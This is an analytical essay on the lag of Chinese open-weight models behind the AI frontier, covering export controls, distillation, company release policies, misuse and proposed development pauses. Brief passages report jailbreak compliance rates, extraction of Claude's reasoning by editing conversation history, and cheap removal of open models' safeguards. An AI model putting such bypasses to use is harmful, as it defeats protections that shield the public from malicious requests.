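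Measurements since June don't show the divergence. On Artificial Analysis's indices, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 2.1 months behind when Moonshot published its weights in November. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap in cyber skills had stayed roughly the same. Lambert also predicted that Chinese developers would have trouble raising money as soon as late 2026, but DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about $11 billion between them in June and July.

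Yet six months is a short time to test an argument about the next five to ten years, and Lambert expected funding problems to take another three to nine months to affect the models. The strongest evidence for Lambert's argument comes from Amazon's private set of very long tasks, on which Fable 5.2 scored more than five times as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The advantage should appear first on long tasks because those are what agents do for paying customers. Also, if the frontier speeds up, a constant lag in months means a growing gap in points.

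Epoch AI suggested in April 2026 that the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same, because companies with more compute can run more copies of the best models as researchers. Epoch thought this effect might already be noticeable and would probably become much larger within a few years.

### Figures that would settle the question

Outsiders can see what companies release and, since November, a few numbers about what they don't release, but not when a model finished training, how much of the work AI did, or what the companies would have achieved without it. METR's researchers had unusual access to Anthropic but could publish very little of the data. One Anthropic researcher they quoted favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which is redacted in the published version. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,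 2026) reports that ordinary tests are also becoming less useful because the relevant skills are getting harder to measure.

The most helpful data would be the loss of every leading laboratory's models on the same text, with the date each model finished training. Companies would have to measure loss per character because their models split text into tokens differently. OpenAI could start alone by running open-weight models on its codebase, using those whose developers have published the pretrained version. This would give the first estimate of the open models' lag that training for benchmarks could not have improved.

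Raschka would like to see OpenAI's loss plotted against training compute, which would separate gains due to better methods from gains due to bigger training runs. Davidson wants companies to publish how much more efficient their algorithms become every few months, and at what scale they measure it. These figures would help show whether AI-assisted research is accelerating or just using up a backlog.

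The most useful evidence on whether one company is pulling away from the others would be another break in a developer's trend. If the pace of progress at Google or Moonshot now doubles, as it did at OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025, that would suggest that a method is spreading from one developer to the next. If Anthropic's pace doubles again while OpenAI's and Google's stay the same, a single leader becomes much more likely.

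## Laws and company policies that decide whether weights stay open

Open models have stayed close to the frontier because a few companies, most of them Chinese, keep publishing weights. The American and Chinese governments could stop this, and so could the companies. By early December 2026 neither government had banned open-weight releases, but both were restricting related trade in chips, AI services and whole companies.

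### American orders and proposals

The Trump administration officially favours open models. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 says they could become global standards in business and research, and therefore have geostrategic value. It leaves each developer to decide whether to release its models' weights, and proposes help such as easier access to computing for start-ups and academics. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models less than two weeks later, but it had announced the project in March, so the plan did not cause that release.

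Most of the government's later measures concern China, and only some of them are binding.

| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Support for American open models | July 2025 | Stated policy |
| Limits on selling advanced chips to China | Since October 2022 | In force, partly relaxed in December 2025 |
| Limits on remote use of American chips | November 2026 | Interim final rule |
| Advisory on distillation | September 2026 | Advice to companies |
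| Federal guidance on distillation | October 2026 | Bill in Congress |
| Civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI | October 2026 | Ordered |
| Companies to disclose their use of Chinese models | November 2026 | Under discussion |

The remote-use rule may matter most. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, explains that export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so Alibaba and ByteDance could reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to close this gap, but the bill stalled in the Senate. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule, which can take effect before public comment. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the rule blocks Chinese AI firms from using advanced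 American chips remotely. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) adds that it restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. By ChinaTalk's estimate, more than a third of Chinese companies' computing power is abroad, so they could lose a lot of it if the department can enforce the rule.

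Measures against distillation are weaker. In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory that recommends defences against it but forbids nothing. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategies. This is a much stronger claim than Lambert's estimate that distillation saves a few months in some fields. A bill described by Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, would have the government's standards institute develop guidance.

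Anthropic has acted faster than Congress. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that in October the company stopped users from editing conversation history, a technique that had helped them extract Claude's reasoning.

### Why Washington has not banned Chinese models

The strictest American restriction on Chinese models applies only to government use. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that on 21 October China protested an order for federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. The Chinese commerce ministry also objected to recent sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets.

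Private companies remain free to use the models. The administration has considered requiring them to disclose this use on their websites, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The requirement would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. Officials hoped that publicity would discourage companies from using the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

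A ban on downloads would be hard to enforce. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls work only at certain chokepoints (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A ban might also be unconstitutional, since it is unclear whether American law treats weights as speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

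Putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, would probably not keep their models out of the United States. The list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, not what they may download from it. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says that a listing would effectively block American access to the developers' technology. But USCC records that Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face's security team could still run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026.

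Two House committees that investigated Chinese models for seven months want the government to do more. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November, compares the models to the cheap Huawei network equipment that Congress set aside $5 billion to remove. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast because companies can modify it, rename it and build it into other products. The committees' recommendations start with building an American alternative and finding out where Chinese models are running.

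The committees concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers wanted. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later. Ergo, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Thinking Machines' Inkling together give American customers a real choice, but Ergo was much further behind the frontier at its release than Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its own.

### Why Beijing has favoured open release

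USCC's *Two Loops* explains China's policy through two cycles that reinforce each other. In the digital loop, developers publish cheap models, people around the world adopt and improve them, and the improvements attract more users. In the physical loop, factories, logistics networks and robots use the models and produce data that developers can train on. Beijing encourages this by treating data as a factor of production, like land or labour, and letting companies record it as an asset.

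American chip controls mostly affect the digital loop, because a factory can run a small open model without the newest chips. China could therefore gain a valuable advantage in robotics and manufacturing while remaining behind in general AI. But production-line data probably does little to speed up AI research, so the physical loop would not help China much in keeping up with a rival whose research is accelerating.

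Chinese developers also give up less by publishing weights than American ones would. According to USCC, Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software, and the government subsidises the use of models and the electricity for data centres. USCC leaves open whether China prefers openness or has adapted to a shortage of chips. If the shortage is the main reason for openness, a better supply of chips could weaken China's policy of keeping weights open.

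The House committees see a plan to make other countries dependent on China. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". But open weights are a poor tool for this because users would depend on China only for the next model and could switch if another developer offered a good one.

Chinese officials' enthusiasm for open models may not last. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's AI policy has shifted between control and growth depending on the state of the economy and leaders' confidence in the country's technology. After DeepSeek's success, confidence was high but the economy was weak, which made the next policy shift unusually hard to predict. In July 2026, Xi Jinping again praised open source at a conference in Shanghai. Laboratory leaders there said they felt no pressure to close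 their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. But the government was reportedly already discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models.

### China's draft export controls

The limits China proposed on 16 October were milder than those reports had suggested. MOFCOM's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. MOFCOM accepted comments until 15 November. The only rule that took effect immediately requires exporters to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign party take control of its owner.

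Under the draft, a large model's core technology would need an export licence if the model meets any one of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. 荣 (2026) lists these conditions in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* and applies them to four models. The notice exempts technology that is already public.

| Model | Condition met | Weights | Effect of the draft |
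|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion parameters | Published | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion parameters | Open version published | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Among the top ten | Published | Exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion parameters | Closed | Not exempt |

Export restrictions would have a limited effect even on ERNIE 5.0. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, but Baidu would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's own servers.

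China would grant automatic licences for future open releases, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that companies could basically export as soon as they reported. The Biden administration took a similar approach in January 2025, when it introduced a rule that required licences to export closed weights trained with at least 10²⁶ operations but exempted open weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply.

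Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on 4 November, 19 days after registration began. This is some evidence of how the Chinese system works in practice. But even an automatic licence would give officials a way to delay or refuse releases if they changed their minds.

The draft's cyber provisions are the most likely to affect open models. They prohibit exporting technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. Officials could read them as covering only specialised tools, or any general model that is good at hacking. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are both very good at hacking, so the broader reading could stop the releases that have kept open models closest to the frontier.

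China has been much stricter about the sale of AI companies than about the release of weights. According to 荣, Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore, for at least $2 billion. China prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. China therefore lets foreigners use its finished models but is trying to keep the people and know-how needed to build the next ones.

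### Meta, Alibaba and Baidu change course

Companies' public reasons for opening or closing their models have been a poor guide to what they do next. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that Meta lost little by publishing its models because its business did not depend on selling access to them, and that it did not want to rely on a rival's closed technology. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026, then published a version of the model in October. It now releases weights again, with conditions for large resellers.

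Safety concerns remained between April and October, but the market had changed because customers could now get a very strong model, Kimi K3, without Meta. A closed model that is not the best is hard to sell, and Meta still earns its money from advertising.

Alibaba sells cloud computing, and releasing a free model can bring in customers who need somewhere to run it. The company published most of its Qwen models but kept some of the largest closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025. In spring 2026, Epoch AI and Anthropic both saw signs that Chinese developers were turning away from open release. Yet by October an open version of Qwen3.8-Max was available, and it is larger than any Qwen model Alibaba published in 2025. Alibaba's record is mixed, but more open than Epoch AI and Anthropic expected.

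Baidu has changed its policy on open weights twice. In 2024 its chief executive, Robin Li, argued that open models would fall further behind. After DeepSeek's R1 attracted users around the world, Baidu released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models in June 2025. It then kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, so in late 2026 it offers older open models and a closed flagship.

All three companies seem to publish when they need users and withhold when they think they can charge for access, which is roughly what the model by Mladenovic and colleagues predicts once revenue is added. Moonshot is in a less secure position than Alibaba because it has no other business to fund its research. Its licence for Kimi K3 already requires large resellers to sign a separate agreement, a less drastic way to earn money than closing the weights. If that brings in too little, or if Moonshot overtakes the American companies, it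 will have good reasons to close its best model.

### Anthropic's case for a long American lead

Anthropic argues in its May paper that the United States should try to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. Computing power is the most important ingredient of AI, and developers also need it to discover better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research, an advantage in chips will compound. Anthropic cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that covert distillation is illegal.

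In Anthropic's good scenario, China does not get the most important American capabilities of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to repair their computer systems, write the rules for AI and negotiate from strength. Anthropic fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best AI for surveillance and repression on a scale that human officials could never manage. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, as they were in late 2026.

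The paper also argues that a close race discourages caution on both sides, and that Chinese developers are already less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When testers used a common technique to bypass models' restrictions, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

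A long lead over China would do little to ease the race between American companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the pressure to cut safety precautions depends on how far the leader is ahead of second place, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which are only weeks apart, are both American. The lead over China would help only if it made the US government more willing to slow its own companies down. Anthropic expects it would, because governments would no longer fear falling behind, but they could also decide that the lead was worth extending.

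Trying to lock in a US lead could also make China race harder. If the Chinese government expects to be shut out by 2028, it has more reason to pool its companies' chips or steal weights, as it does in the scenario *AI 2027*. Anthropic argues that safety talks have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead, but there is little evidence for this so far. In September 2026, with Chinese models a few months behind, the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. These steps are modest, but the two countries agreed to them without the United States having a 12-month lead.

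The plan might also fail because capability spreads anyway. Chow writes that some experts estimated the American lead at three years or more when chip controls began in October 2022, and it has since fallen to months. China might have caught up even sooner without the controls, which smuggling and remote access weakened. But the plan needs the lag to grow several-fold within two years, so its supporters have to explain why tighter versions of the same policies would reverse the trend. Anthropic's answer is that AI-driven research will make compute matter more. If so, the lead would come mainly from a takeoff, and the controls would determine how well China could respond to it.

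Tighter controls would probably lengthen China's lag somewhat, and the November rule will help test this. Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter controls because they would weaken its cheapest competitors.

### Misuse that nobody can recall

The main security argument against open weights is that a developer cannot withdraw a model after discovering what people do with it. The House Homeland Security Committee cites GLM-5.3, which made hacking capabilities like those of Mythos Preview available to everyone. Users can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

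The committees also describe a recent case in which an attacker broke into some of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over several days in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Defenders of openness reply that a release is responsible only for the harm it adds beyond what attackers could do with other tools, a principle Commey takes from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues. The Korean attacker might have managed with a closed model bought through a reseller. But the company running that model could have noticed the attack and closed the account, so the lack of supervision may have helped the attacker as much as the model's capability did.

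Restricted access has greatly helped some defenders. The makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. But small companies and hospitals were not among the partners selected for access, and they may have to wait for an open model to get similar help. Open weights also let them keep sensitive data on their own machines and check how a model behaves.

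The other reason to publish weights is to keep power from becoming concentrated. If only two or three companies have the best AI, they can decide who may use it and for what, and a government could take control of it through them. Commey lists this kind of political capture as a possible drawback of closed access. Open weights give everyone else a model to fall back on, but a model that is months behind would offer limited protection against an owner whose AI was improving very fast.

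Whether the benefits of releasing weights outweigh the risks depends on the kind of harm. Defenders can use a hacking model to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit, so wide access has a large benefit. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon has no equally quick defensive use, because vaccines and protective equipment take far longer to distribute than a software update. The case for withholding weights is therefore much stronger in biology. A developer that wants to release a general model's hacking skills but not its biology skills has to remove the biology skills before release.

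### Pausing with followers close behind

A developer that pauses alone can delay frontier AI only by the length of its lead. Anthropic decided in November to delay its next frontier model by at least six weeks, which would use up about all of its lead over OpenAI. A longer pause would mostly change which company was first.

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused, they would keep their lead only until the Chinese company Moonshot caught up. If they had stopped when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, their lead would have lasted about five months, because Moonshot published the weights of a model that beat Fable 5 148 days later. It might have lasted longer, since Moonshot would have had no newer American models to learn from. The companies could gain perhaps another three months by stopping at their best unreleased models and keeping those secret.

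Open weights increase the number of developers that an agreement to limit AI development has to cover. Once Moonshot publishes a model near the agreed limit, any developer with enough chips can start from there, even one that was a year behind. If only American companies paused, several outsiders could therefore pass them at about the same time. To prevent this, the agreement would have to stop trailing developers from publishing such models or cover everyone able to train them further.

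That has some chance of working. All nine developers with good evidence of being within a year of the frontier are American or Chinese, so two governments could cover them. Large clusters of chips are also easier to find than copies of a file. The hard part is trust. The United States issued its October order and sanctions only a month after the two countries had agreed to talk. In its protest against them, China still asked Washington to use the new dialogue.

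### Altman and Brockman's limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a version of such an agreement. According to The Next Web, laboratories would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which Pachocki had described eight days earlier.

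A limit on perplexity would miss some of the progress it is supposed to restrict. Perplexity hardly reflected OpenAI's gains between GPT-4o and o3, because they came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that the measure is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more of that training. The problem is worse with open models, since one company could publish a model just inside the limit and others could add the reinforcement learning. However, anyone can measure the perplexity of published pretrained weights without the developer's help, which outsiders cannot do with a secret model.

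A limit on computing power would be no simpler. One threshold in China's draft is 10²⁶ operations, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer to train.

The safeguards condition would be hardest on open-weight developers. A closed company can promise to monitor users and cut off the dangerous ones, but Moonshot can do neither once someone has downloaded its model. When its models reached the first limit where misuse becomes a serious danger, Moonshot might have to stop publishing weights, even though it has too few chips to serve all its customers and relies on other firms to serve the rest. Moonshot would do better to stay out of the agreement unless it got something in return, such as access to computing power.

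Each limit would also bring the competitors closer together. If the leaders waited six months for permission to continue, a follower three months behind would reach the limit halfway through the wait. They would all then start the next stage at the same time, and without a lead that left time for caution, they could slow down again only by agreement.

Short lags make the first agreement easier to accept, because the leader gives up an advantage of only a few weeks or months and the follower need not fear that the limit will keep it far behind. With the 24-month lead that Anthropic wants, American companies could pause for up to two years without China's consent, if they agreed among themselves.
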